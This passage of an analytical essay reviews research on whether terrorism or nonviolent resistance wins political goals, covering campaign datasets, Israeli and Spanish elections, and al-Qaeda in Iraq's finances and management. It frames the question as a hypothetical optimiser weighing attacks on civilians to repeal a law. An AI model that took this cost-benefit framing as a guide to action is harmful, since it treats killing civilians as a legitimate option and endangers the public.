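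East Timor's independence movement used both guerrilla war and peaceful protest against Indonesia. The war began after Indonesia invaded in 1975. By 1980 Indonesian forces had almost destroyed the armed resistance, and nearly a third of the population had died. From 1988 a student-led network organised protests in East Timor and in Indonesia itself. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession. A British film-maker recorded the killings, and the US Congress cut funding for Indonesian military training the following year. East Timor voted for independence in 1999. By then the Cold War had ended and Indonesia's dictator had fallen during an economic crisis, so the change of method doesn't fully explain the outcome.

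### How much of the advantage is real?

Many campaigns use both violent and nonviolent methods, so researchers have to decide how to classify them. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as violent if it committed a significant amount of violence. Suppose a movement starts with marches, the army shoots the marchers, and the survivors take up arms and lose. The failure may then count against violence, although peaceful protest failed first. The opposite error is also possible, because in a later version of the data about 40 percent of the "nonviolent" campaigns had a violent fringe, which may have helped or hurt them.

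In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), Alexei Anisin argues that unarmed violence, such as rioting, should be treated as a separate category. Anisin also added omitted cases and campaigns from the nineteenth century, which put the nonviolent success rate at 48 percent, only a little below 53 percent. Rioters who fight the police are also doing something very different from people who set out to kill civilians.

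Failed campaigns missing from the data are a more serious problem. A peaceful movement that the police break up in its first month may never be recorded, while a failed insurgency is more likely to be recorded because it leaves thousands dead. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, describes a search by Fabrice Lehoucq that found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had gaps, but replied that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for including a campaign.

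Missing cases would lower the nonviolent success rate from 53 percent to 26, and so close the raw gap, only if researchers had overlooked slightly more failed nonviolent campaigns than the total number of nonviolent campaigns they found. The violent list is also incomplete, since a dataset that requires 1,000 battle deaths leaves out any armed group that the police catch before it has fought a war, as happens to most terrorist groups.

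The statistical models are more fragile than the raw gap in success rates. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, reported eight models that held other factors constant, and Dworschak reran them all. The three models that used all 323 campaigns showed a clear advantage for nonviolence. The other five used between 134 and 163 campaigns, and only two of them showed an advantage, which was weak. In simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main result.

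Some of this fragility comes from holding the number of participants constant. If unarmed campaigns win because more people join them, comparing campaigns of equal size removes the advantage the theory predicts. But there may also be a selection effect, because a group with an unpopular cause can't draw large crowds and may take up arms instead. Such a group would gain much less by disarming.

Nonviolent campaigns may also have faced easier opponents. Chenoweth (2020) replies in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* that most governments meet unarmed movements with force, and that the advantage of nonviolent campaigns remains after controlling for regime type, use of repression and military strength. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a split inside the ruling party that both encourages protest and makes the government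 likely to fall.

Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts (2022), whose work Borbáth and Dollbaum re-examined, found that nonviolent campaigns succeed less often for excluded ethnic minorities than for other groups. This is discouraging for some of the groups with the strongest grievances, but it doesn't show that violence would work better for them.

The dispute continued in 2026. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) concluded that the book had misreported some results and that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for nonviolence. They added that this does not show that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables that April, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists their August working paper, *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong*.

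I think "twice as effective" is too confident as a causal claim. But doubt about the size of the nonviolent advantage isn't evidence that violence works better, and even critics of this research don't find that armed campaigns generally outperform unarmed ones. Stephan and Chenoweth did not compare terrorism directly. The violent campaigns they studied were mostly insurgencies that fought soldiers, and rebels who use terrorism seem to do worse than other rebels.

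### Success has become rarer

Chenoweth's 2020 update covers 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had finished. The overall success rates barely changed from the earlier figures, at 51 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent for violent ones. Both kinds of campaign succeeded much less often in the last decade covered.

| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded |
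|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| 2010–2019 | under 34% | 8% |

In the 1990s, 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded. That rate has since fallen, so λ is probably lower for a movement trying to bring down a government than it was a generation ago. The decline does not favour violence, because the success rate of violent campaigns fell further. Compared with the averages for the whole period, the nonviolent rate fell by about a third and the violent rate by more than two thirds.

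Armed campaigns have become uncommon, so the 8 percent rests on relatively few cases. The data also end before the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, Syrian rebels took Damascus in 2024, and mass protests drove out the leaders of Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024. A version covering campaigns up to 2021 exists, but Chenoweth's page gives no release date for it. In 2025, Harvard Magazine still put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 below 34 percent.

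Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, gives a much bleaker figure. It estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. This may partly be because movements for democracy are a narrower group than all campaigns against governments. Still, anyone planning a campaign against a dictator should probably not assume a one in three chance of success.

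A capable agent could avoid some of the causes of the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success. In 2020 Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements themselves. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent, and organisers relied on marches, which are easy to arrange online, instead of strikes, which do more economic damage.

By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to what governments did. Security forces were defecting less often, partly because rulers had purged disloyal officers and trained the rest to resist appeals from the crowd. Organisers cannot easily change this, although Chenoweth suggests concentrating on business leaders and others whose loyalty is weaker. Chenoweth's rule of thumb, that governments almost always yield once 3.5 percent of the population takes part in a campaign at its peak, has also failed in Bahrain and Brunei.

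### What one more protester is worth

An organisation trying to get one law repealed needs to know how much spending the next ten units of its budget would improve its chances. Success rates for revolutions are of little use for estimating this. The organisation also can't just compare places with large and small protests, because large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters.

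*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) uses rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the first nationwide rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. Rain kept people at home in some counties. Among counties where rain was equally likely, which ones got it that day was close to random, so later differences between the wet and dry counties should reflect the rallies.

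In counties where it did not rain on the day of the protests, the Republican vote in the 2010 House elections was higher by about 1 percent of the population, or roughly 12 extra votes for each extra protester. The margin of error runs from about 4 to 21 votes, and even 4 is a large effect for one person's afternoon at a protest. The study's nationwide estimate of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra votes implies about 7 per protester.

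The rallies also affected sitting legislators. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group used to score them, and Democrats there were about 9 percentage points more likely to retire. The effects of that one afternoon had not faded a year and a half later, seemingly because people who met at the rallies formed local groups, raised money and recruited others.

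As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on April days from 1980 to 2008, when there were no rallies. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large. But besides reducing attendance, rain can spoil the mood and keep reporters away, in which case the estimate overstates each protester's effect. These rallies also launched a movement that fitted the views of a major party, so a later rally for an obscure cause would surely achieve less.

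Winning votes does not always change policy. The Tea Party wanted to repeal the health care law that President Obama signed in 2010, and its supporters helped Republicans win the House that year. But the Republicans' main attempt at repeal failed in the Senate by one vote in 2017.

Lobbying can target the law itself. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports an experiment in which constituents phoned a randomly chosen group of Michigan state legislators about a pending bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. If the organisation could get the same effect with 30 undecided legislators, it would gain 3.6 votes on average, which would change the result only if the vote were close.

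Money seems to have a much smaller effect on the outcome. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying expenditure only very slightly changed the probability that a policy would be enacted. The average return was still over 130 percent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. A small Δ can therefore justify the expense when an attempt uses few resources and puts nothing else at risk. An attack that changed the odds by the same amount would also have to make up for d × W, the expected loss from being put out of action.

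The value of litigation is harder to estimate. A court can strike down a law in a single judgment, which is what the organisation wants, but a judgment that requires officials to act may achieve little by itself. Gerald Rosenberg notes in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that ten years after the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation, only about 1 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The number rose quickly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and backed the ruling with federal money. Lawsuits and lobbying may therefore achieve more together than separately.

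### Does a violent wing help the moderates?

Some activists accept that violence repels people but argue that it can still help the cause. If one group smashes windows, a government may prefer to deal with a group that only marches. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when the violence discredits everyone on the same side.

In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had about 800 Americans read about a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters, and varied which side used violence. When the anti-racists were violent, readers thought them less reasonable, supported them less, and became more supportive of the white nationalists.

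The 2022 paper *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* describes two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and not from radical demands. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison, even though it had changed nothing itself.

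The two results are compatible because the violent group loses support while a moderate group in the same movement gains some. An unconstrained optimiser would accept being disliked by everyone if the law were repealed, so the moderate group's gain is a real argument for violence by the optimiser's standards.

I see two problems with it. First, the participants read about two separate groups, whereas a government has every reason to blur the distinction. In Chenoweth's data, movements that included some armed violence tended to do worse, because the violence gave governments an excuse for indiscriminate repression. Governments sometimes infiltrate movements to provoke it. This is only a correlation, and movements that are already losing may be more likely to turn violent. But Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), which uses rainfall to estimate causal effects as the Tea Party study does,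 also suggests that violence backfires. Wasow estimates that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

A group can also look radical without violence. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so its evidence is weaker than an experiment's. But if blocking a road can increase support for moderates, an agent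 that wants that effect has little reason to use violence.

None of these studies tested the killing of civilians. Property destruction and street fighting are much milder, but even they measurably set back the people who use them.

### Costs that nobody has counted

Almost none of this research records the resources each campaign used. Success rates alone can't show which method achieves more for the same effort, and the answer can depend on how one measures effort.

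A hypothetical insurgency with 1,000 members and a 26 percent chance of success has about 49 times as much chance per member as an unarmed movement with 100,000 members and a 53 percent chance. But if each fighter gives 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, and the average marcher gives ten hours, the insurgency uses 10 million hours and the movement 1 million. The movement then has about 20 times as much chance of success per hour. Neither calculation includes the fighters' risk of death or long prison sentences.

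Unarmed campaigns may also take fewer hours. Stockholm University's *Nonviolent Movements Not Only Win — They Win Faster* (2026) describes a study led by Ilker Kalin, which found that nonviolent movements tend to succeed sooner than violent ones.

Most of those hours come from volunteers. A group with a hundred units to spend might pay for organisers and leaflets, but it can't simply buy a crowd, and in the United States 3.5 percent of the population is nearly 12 million people. The success rates of mass movements are close to irrelevant for a cause that almost nobody likes. Its realistic options are persuasion, litigation or a narrow bargain with a legislator, and the research covers those least.

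The best estimates of what a little more effort adds also come from the United States, where protesters can usually go home afterwards and legislators have to face voters. Under a government that jails critics and controls the courts, calling a legislator may achieve nothing and marching may get people killed, so λ could be close to zero for years. In Syria in 2011, Bashar al-Assad answered peaceful protests with military force, and the country fell into civil war. An armed rebel offensive removed him in 2024, after more than thirteen years and hundreds of thousands of deaths. A defender of violence can fairly point out that the protests hadn't removed him, but the rebels who did were an army that captured cities. Capturing cities is different from attacking civilians, and a small organisation with a limited budget could never have done it.

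## How attacks change public opinion and votes

An organisation that attacks civilians to get a law repealed needs frightened voters to want the repeal, or at least to stop opposing it. If the attacks instead lead voters to elect the law's defenders, the change in the chance of repeal (Δ) may be negative. The effect on voters is one of the few parts of Δ that researchers can measure, using polls and election results.

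### Why natural experiments help

Places that suffer attacks usually differ in other ways from places that don't. *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2007) reports that in the 1999 Israeli election, the right-wing parties' vote share was 26 percentage points higher in localities where terrorists had killed someone since the previous election than elsewhere. But Israeli settlements in the occupied territories suffered more deaths than other localities and voted heavily for the right anyway, so the attacks can't explain the whole gap.

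If polls in one country show a change in opinion after an attack, a recession or a failed round of peace talks at the same time may have contributed to it.

A natural experiment uses an accident of place or timing unrelated to what people already believed. Suppose support for a concession rises from 40 to 46 percent in a town that suffers an attack, and from 50 to 53 percent in a town that doesn't. Other events in the country presumably added about 3 points in both towns, which leaves 3 points for the attack. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that support would have changed by the same amount in both towns without the attack, though the towns can start at different levels. It fails if attackers pick towns where opinion is already shifting.

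When an attack happens partway through a survey, researchers can also compare people who answered before it with people who answered after, because which group a person falls into is largely a matter of chance.

### Israelis became more willing to give up territory

*Does Terrorism Work?* (Gould and Klor, 2010) provides the strongest causal evidence that terrorism can move opinion the attackers' way. Gould and Klor combined surveys from before each of Israel's six parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2006 with records of civilian deaths in 18 subdistricts. The surveys asked Jewish Israelis whether they would give up territory in exchange for peace, which was broadly what the Palestinian groups wanted. Gould and Klor tested whether opinion changed more in the subdistricts where deaths had risen most in the twelve months before an election. They controlled for national trends and for each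 person's age, education, religious observance and other characteristics.

Attacks at first made people more willing to give up territory, but the effect weakened as deaths mounted and eventually reversed. This pattern appeared only when the analysis allowed the effect to vary with the number of deaths. When the analysis assumed that each additional death had the same effect, it showed no effect.

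The 2003 election followed the worst year in the data, in which attackers killed 275 civilians. Gould and Klor estimated that these attacks made the median respondent 4.2 percentage points more likely to support territorial concessions. For comparison, religious Israelis were about 22 points less likely than secular ones to support concessions. The effect of attacks was larger among groups that usually lean right, including religious and less educated people.

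In seven of the 102 combinations of subdistrict and year, deaths had reached the level at which any more would harden opinion. In one of these, Jerusalem in 2003, the year's attacks had, by the estimate, made people less willing to make concessions than they would have been with no attacks. As the killing continues, people may stop believing that the attackers' aims are limited, which would fit correspondent inference theory.

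The result survived most of the checks. Local opinion did not predict where attackers would strike in the following years, so they probably did not choose places by their politics. Leaving out Jerusalem and Tel Aviv made little difference. The survey question changed several times, which is a bigger concern. When Gould and Klor used only the surveys from 1996 onwards, the effect was weaker, and in one version they could no longer distinguish it from chance. But it was strong between 2003 and 2006, when the wording stayed the same.

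A bigger limitation is that the method compares places within Israel, so it removes any effect that attacks had on the whole country. Suppose an attack in Haifa lowered support for concessions by 1 point in Haifa and by 5 points everywhere else. The comparison would show a gain of 4 points for Haifa, even though support had fallen across the country. Attacks could equally have raised support nationally, in which case the study understates their effect. National support for concessions rose from about 40 percent in 1988 to 57 percent in 2006, which makes it less likely that attacks caused a large national drop. But those years also included the Oslo Accords and several rounds of negotiation, which could have raised support themselves.

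A group also has little control over whether it stays on the favourable side of the curve. Several Palestinian organisations were attacking at once, and Israelis seemed to react the same way whichever one was responsible. So each group's results depended on how many people the others killed.

### They also voted for the right

Attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, but also more likely to vote for the parties that had traditionally refused to give it up. Gould and Klor found this shift in voting in their surveys, and Berrebi and Klor had already found it in election results.

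Berrebi and Klor studied five elections from 1988 to 2003 in more than 220 localities, measuring the right-wing bloc's share of the combined vote for the right-wing and left-wing blocs. Each death from terrorism in the three months before an election raised that share by 0.45 percentage points in the locality where it happened. Fatal attacks killed almost three people on average, so a typical one raised the share by about 1.35 points.

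Each death also raised the right's vote share in every other locality, by about 0.06 percentage points in a version of the analysis that estimated this effect separately. That is small, but it applied to the entire electorate, and the two blocs were close. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it relies on differences in the national death toll across just five elections.

Berrebi and Klor found that attacks increased votes for the right whichever bloc was in office, so voters were not simply punishing the government for failing to protect them. They apparently trusted the right more on security. The local effect came mainly from left-leaning places, where more voters could still be persuaded.

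Rockets from Gaza, which have landed in southern Israel since 2001, created another natural experiment. As their range grew, they threatened towns that had been too far away. When a town came within range depended on its distance from Gaza, not on its politics. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and voting*, compared towns inside and outside the range and found that the right-wing vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher inside it, so the threat alone was apparently enough to change votes.

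In *Rockets and votes*, Elster (2019) used property owners' compensation claims to measure rocket damage. In elections between 1999 and 2015, an extra thousand claims in a locality raised the right's share of the vote there by about 4 percentage points.

Gould and Klor reconcile the two sets of results by arguing that the right-wing parties had moved left. In 1988 the platform of Likud, the main right-wing party, ruled out any Palestinian state or division of the land. By 2009 Likud was offering territorial concessions for a reliable peace agreement. A voter could therefore switch from left to right without becoming less willing to compromise. If they are right, attacks moved the whole political spectrum towards the Palestinian position, though someone who looked only at election results would conclude the opposite.

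This explanation may be correct, but the evidence that attacks caused the parties to move is much weaker than the evidence about individual opinions. A party has the same platform in every district, so comparing districts can't show what changed it. The remaining evidence is a comparison of platforms two decades apart, and many things besides terrorism affected Israeli politics during that time.

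### Madrid, March 2004

The 2004 Madrid train bombings are the most famous case of an attack that seems to have decided an election. On 11 March, jihadists bombed commuter trains and killed more than 190 people. The conservative government, which had supported the invasion of Iraq, had been ahead in the polls. Three days after the bombings, it lost to the Socialists, who had promised to bring Spain's troops home from Iraq and did so within months.

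Spaniards living abroad had already voted by post before the Madrid bombings of March 2004. In *Voting after the Bombings* (2011), the economist José Montalvo compared how their votes had changed since earlier elections with how the votes of residents in Spain had changed. His estimates imply that without the bombings the conservatives would have won with between 42 and 45 percent of the vote, against about 37 percent for the Socialists. The actual result was almost the reverse. The method assumes that without the bombings votes at home and abroad would have changed in the same way, which is reasonable but impossible to check for that week.

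Valentina Bali's *Terror and Elections* (2007) used surveys of individual voters and reached a compatible conclusion. The attacks led some people to vote who would probably have stayed at home, and led others to switch to the opposition.

Neither study can separate the effect of the bombings from the effect of the government's response. The government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible, even as evidence pointed to jihadists, and many Spaniards concluded that it was lying to protect itself. Some voters may have turned against it for that reason. The great majority of Spaniards had also opposed the Iraq war from the start, so the Socialists' promise was popular before the attack. For the incoming government, the cost of the concession, called V in the earlier discussion of a government's decision, was close to zero or even negative.

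The withdrawal did not end the conflict between Spain and the jihadists. Members of the same network tried to attack a railway line less than three weeks after the election, and the new government sent more troops to Afghanistan that summer.

ETA killed people in Spain for decades, but its attacks seem to have had no effect comparable to the one in 2004. In *Using a natural experiment to estimate the electoral consequences of terrorist attacks* (2018), Laia Balcells and Gerard Torrats-Espinosa studied eight ETA attacks, from 1989 to 1997, that happened while pollsters were in the middle of a survey. They found that deadly attacks made people more likely to say they would vote, but had no consistent effect on support for the governing party. Some victims were soldiers and police officers, so not all the attacks were on civilians.

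### The average reaction

Israel and Spain are too unusual to be good guides to what happens elsewhere. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) pooled 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, covering more than 400,000 people in about 30 countries. People who had experienced terrorism more, or were more worried or angry about it, tended to be more hostile to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants (a correlation of 0.126), more conservative (0.131) and more attached to their nation and its leaders (0.090).

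These effects are small. A correlation of 0.13 means that terrorism accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's attitudes, since 0.13 squared is about 0.017. In Godefroidt's illustration, someone who starts out neutral towards illegal immigrants, at 50 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), would end up at about 43.

Even that probably exaggerates the effect of an attack. Many of the studies only asked people how much they feared terrorism and what they thought about politics, and conservative people may have been more fearful to begin with. Studies of reactions to a specific act of violence found a correlation of just 0.072 with conservatism and 0.044 with hostility to outgroups, and Godefroidt could not distinguish the latter from zero.

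The third reaction, in which people unite behind their leaders, is known as a rally-round-the-flag effect. It would matter a lot to an attacker, because a leader whose approval has just jumped can more easily refuse a demand. But the effect is largely an American reaction to September 11, 2001. The correlation between terrorism and support for leaders was 0.224 in studies of those attacks, 0.061 in the other studies, and close to zero in Israel. The sociologist Czymara takes the same view in *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*. In Spain, the government lost the election held three days after the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

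A shift in attitudes doesn't always change votes. In *The (non-)effect of jihadist terrorist attacks on support for the far right*, Vlandas and Halikiopoulou (2024) studied four European countries where attacks happened during surveys. They concluded that attacks affect political attitudes but are unlikely to decisively change which party people prefer.

How much these effects harm the attacker depends on its goal. Hostility to Muslims does not help a group that wants Western voters to accept its demands, but it may suit one that hopes to provoke a crackdown. Godefroidt's three categories also omit willingness to grant the attackers' demands, the attitude that matters most to the organisation seeking repeal. Someone can become more hostile to immigrants after a bombing and still want the troops to come home. Gould and Klor's study is valuable partly because it measured attitudes to the demand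 itself.

The research also has large gaps. About 61 percent of the estimates concern Islamist terrorism and only 2 percent far-right terrorism. Most victims of terrorism live outside the West and Israel, but only seven of the 326 studies come from those regions.

### Has the public become numb?

If people got used to terrorism, each new attack would change opinion less than the one before. Attackers could then expect less backlash, but also less pressure on the government. Several researchers have suggested that people in Western countries have already got used to terrorism, usually to explain why a recent attack had no visible effect on opinion.

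In *Does Islamist Terrorism Still Affect Political Attitudes?* (published online on 14 April 2026), Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez tested the idea in two ways. They first extended Godefroidt's data and narrowed it to Islamist terrorism in Western democracies, which gave them 837 estimates from 170 studies. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 56th, towards tougher security policy, more hostility to outgroups or stronger national feeling.

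The reported effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year from 2001, but this decline almost disappeared once Germann and colleagues adjusted for whether a study was American, the number of deaths and the quality of the research. Most of the early studies were American, and American studies find larger effects. The number of earlier attacks a country had suffered made little difference.

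Germann and colleagues also compared two Islamist attacks around London Bridge, which killed eight people in June 2017 and two in November 2019. Both fell during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their opinions with the parties' policies. The researchers compared the website's users from the three days before each attack with its users from the three days after.

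| Attitude | Change after the 2017 attack | Change after the 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Support for tougher security | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Opposition to immigration | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Feeling English | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |
| Feeling British | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations, and the ranges reflect whether the comparison covered one, two or three days. The reaction in 2019 was slightly weaker on security and immigration, but the questions on those subjects had changed a little, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The effects were still visible on election day in both years.

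Users chose to visit the website, so they were younger and more interested in politics than the average voter, although adjusting for this changed the results little. A more serious problem is that Britain had been through several attacks before 2017, so people might already have become less sensitive to them. Germann and colleagues reply that the effects were about as large as those of earlier attacks, including the London bombings of 2005. Their results can't show what happens where attacks are far more frequent. In Israel, Gould and Klor found that people's reactions changed as deaths accumulated, but at the highest death tolls the reactions reversed rather than weakened.

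### From opinion to policy

A government can ignore public opinion for a long time, especially if a determined minority opposes what most people want. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Gould and Klor accept that terrorism is effective only if changes in opinion lead to changes in policy. Their best example is Israel's withdrawal from Gaza in 2005, which a Likud-led government carried out after the second intifada. The violence very likely contributed to this change in policy, but it's hard to say how far the withdrawal advanced the Palestinian cause. Dov Weissglass, a senior adviser to Prime Minister Ariel Sharon, told the newspaper *Haaretz* in 2004 that the plan would freeze the peace process and so prevent the establishment of a Palestinian state. If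 that was the intention, the government gave up Gaza partly to avoid negotiating over the larger West Bank.

Later events went worse for the attackers. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Gallup found later that year that 25 percent of Israeli adults supported a Palestinian state alongside Israel, down from 61 percent in 2012, though some of that fall came before the attack. In July 2024 the Israeli parliament voted 68 to 9 to oppose such a state. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025, but they were responding mainly to the war in Gaza, and none of them controls the disputed territory.

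Some invented numbers show how little a favourable shift in opinion might be worth to the organisation that wants a law repealed. Suppose its attacks raise public support for repeal by 4.2 points, the same as Gould and Klor's estimate for 2003, and each point of support raises the chance of repeal by half a point. That adds 2.1 points. Suppose the attacks also make a party that supports the law 5 points more likely to win the next election, and that a government led by this party is 40 points less likely to repeal it. That subtracts 2 points:

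Δ = (4.2 × 0.5) − (5 × 0.4) = 0.1

In the earlier example, the attack had to add 11 points to the chance of repeal to be a better choice than a voter drive. Even without the election effect, a shift in public support as large as the 4.2 points in Israel would reach that threshold only if each point raised the chance of repeal by 2.6 points. The shift in Israel also followed a year in which several organisations killed 275 civilians, a far larger campaign than the single attack in the example, with far more retaliation to survive.

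Gould and Klor did not test whether peaceful methods would have shifted Israeli opinion more than terrorism did. They write that a diplomatic strategy may well have served the Palestinians better, and that the gains from terrorism may not have been worth what the Palestinian population suffered for them.

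## What groups' accounts and choices reveal

Before copying other groups, the organisation that wants a law repealed would need to know how much of its budget terrorism would take and whether those groups were trying to achieve their stated goals. It could learn little about either from election results and war outcomes, and more from militants' own paperwork and how they behave when circumstances change.

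### The ledgers of al-Qaeda in Iraq

RAND's *An Economic Analysis of the Financial Records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010), one of the most detailed studies of any militant group's finances, analyzes the group's own records from 2005 and 2006, when it was at its strongest. In January 2007, US Marines found nine documents in a ditch, including payrolls from one of the group's districts. Two months later, Iraqi tribal fighters raided a house in Anbar, a mostly Sunni province west of Baghdad, and found a hard drive with the group's accounts for the province.

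The group was run much like a company. It had departments for legal matters, medical care, media and mail, and six districts, each with its own administrators. Between June 2005 and May 2006, the provincial office took in nearly $4.5 million. More than half of that came from selling apparently stolen goods, and about 5 percent came from donations.

RAND concluded that the group needed most of its operating money for salaries. The provincial accounts don't show this directly. Payroll and medical costs made up only 5 percent of provincial spending and direct military spending 10 percent, but 56 percent went to the districts, which had payrolls of their own. The researchers had detailed payrolls from just one district. About half the people listed were dead or in captivity. Their families received two-thirds of the district's personnel budget, and active members received the rest.

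One district is weak evidence, but later documents support the same conclusion. RAND (2016) studied more than 140 documents from the group and its successor, the Islamic State of Iraq, and found that payroll consistently took the largest share of revenue.

A group that supports the families of its dead and imprisoned members pays for each loss for years. Suppose a group keeps 100 active members, pays each of them 1 unit a year, and loses 20 a year to death or prison. It replaces them but keeps paying their wages to their families. After five years it is spending 200 units a year and still has only 100 active members. Ending the family payments would halve its spending, but new recruits would then expect their own families to go unsupported.

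The pay was poor. Members got about $41 a month, plus about $20 for each dependant, regardless of skill or rank. Their households received $1,331 a year on average, while the average household in Anbar earned $6,177. Members also had roughly a 17 percent chance of dying violently each year, about 48 times the civilian rate. RAND calculated that joining meant giving up between 57 and 77 percent of a civilian's expected lifetime income, even though payments to families continued after a member's death.

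These estimates are rough, because some members may have kept part of what they stole and nobody knows what other work they could have found. But the gap is so large that money was probably not the main attraction.

### Why the price of an attack is misleading

Terrorism is thought to be cheap mostly because its materials cost little. In the budget condition, c stands for everything an attack uses up, and materials may be a small part of that.

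Suppose an organisation spends 95 units a year on pay, families, rent, travel and administration, and 5 units on materials for ten attacks. Each attack costs half a unit in materials but 10 units in total. A group that already has such an organisation, and will keep it regardless, can reasonably treat another attack as cheap. An agent deciding whether to take up terrorism has to count all 100 units. A lone attacker avoids the payroll but can't credibly threaten a government with a long campaign.

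RAND also compared the money the provincial office sent to each district with US military records of attacks there. Districts that received more money had more attacks in the same week and over the following month, after the researchers allowed for trends in each district. Each additional attack was associated with extra spending many times the usual estimates of the cost of materials, as one would expect if the money also supported an organisation.

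That statistical link is weaker than it first appears. In a stricter test that controlled for anything particular to a district in each five-week period, none of the spending effects was statistically significant. Fighting may also have increased spending, since the group sent more money to the Ramadi district when its enemies attacked there. The military records probably undercounted attacks on civilians, so they mostly describe an insurgency against soldiers. The payrolls are better evidence of overheads because they don't depend on this link.

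The group's fundraising also did political damage. From June 2006 its monthly revenue more than doubled, and 93 percent of it came from looting and the sale of goods. This put the group in competition with tribes that ran their own smuggling and robbery businesses, and RAND believes this competition helped turn influential tribes against it. In September 2006, 17 tribal leaders formed the Anbar Awakening, which joined American forces in driving the group out. Some of the backlash counted in Δ therefore came from how the group funded its violence, in addition to the violence itself.

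### Secrecy against control

An underground group can't safely phone its workers, publish its accounts or sue a treasurer who steals, as the organisers of a voter drive can. *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro, 2008) describes the resulting trade-off between security and control. Leaders have to delegate work to people they can't watch closely and who often disagree with them about what would help the cause. Leaders can control them with instructions, reports and receipts, but each of these gives the police another way to find the group.

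Shapiro gives several reasons for the disagreement. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful. Operatives in hiding hear less than their leaders about how the public is reacting. Isolation can lead a small cell to value action for its own sake. In the Provisional IRA, units of combat specialists pushed for attacks when the organisation wanted fewer. A former bomb-maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant paramilitary group in Northern Ireland, told Shapiro that its leaders left some "counterproductive" attacks unpunished because they needed to keep their members' support.

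Al-Qaeda in Iraq had the same trouble. RAND cites a letter from February 2006, apparently written by a member of the group's governing council, which told a commander in Ramadi to stop killing people unless they were spies, soldiers or police. The writer warned that otherwise "people will start fighting us in the streets," seven months before the Awakening began.

In Shapiro's model, a leader knows which action would help the cause most, and the operative who will carry it out does not. The leader can send instructions, but doing so makes the government more likely to discover the plan. Suppose a plan carried out exactly as the leader wished would be worth 100 to the cause. Without instructions, the operative would achieve 50 and have an 80 percent chance of avoiding discovery, so the plan is worth 40 on average. With detailed instructions, the operative would achieve 90 but have only a 50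 percent chance of avoiding discovery, so the plan is worth 45 and sending them is the better choice. If instructions added no risk, the plan would be worth 72.

Good management can't remove the loss. In the example, which uses invented numbers, the leader makes the right choice and still gets less than two-thirds of what open communication would allow.

Shapiro points out that the trade-off can remain even when leaders and operatives want exactly the same thing, because the operatives still need information that is dangerous to send. A team of unconstrained optimisers with one shared goal would still have to communicate, even though its members would not quarrel about aims or steal from the budget.

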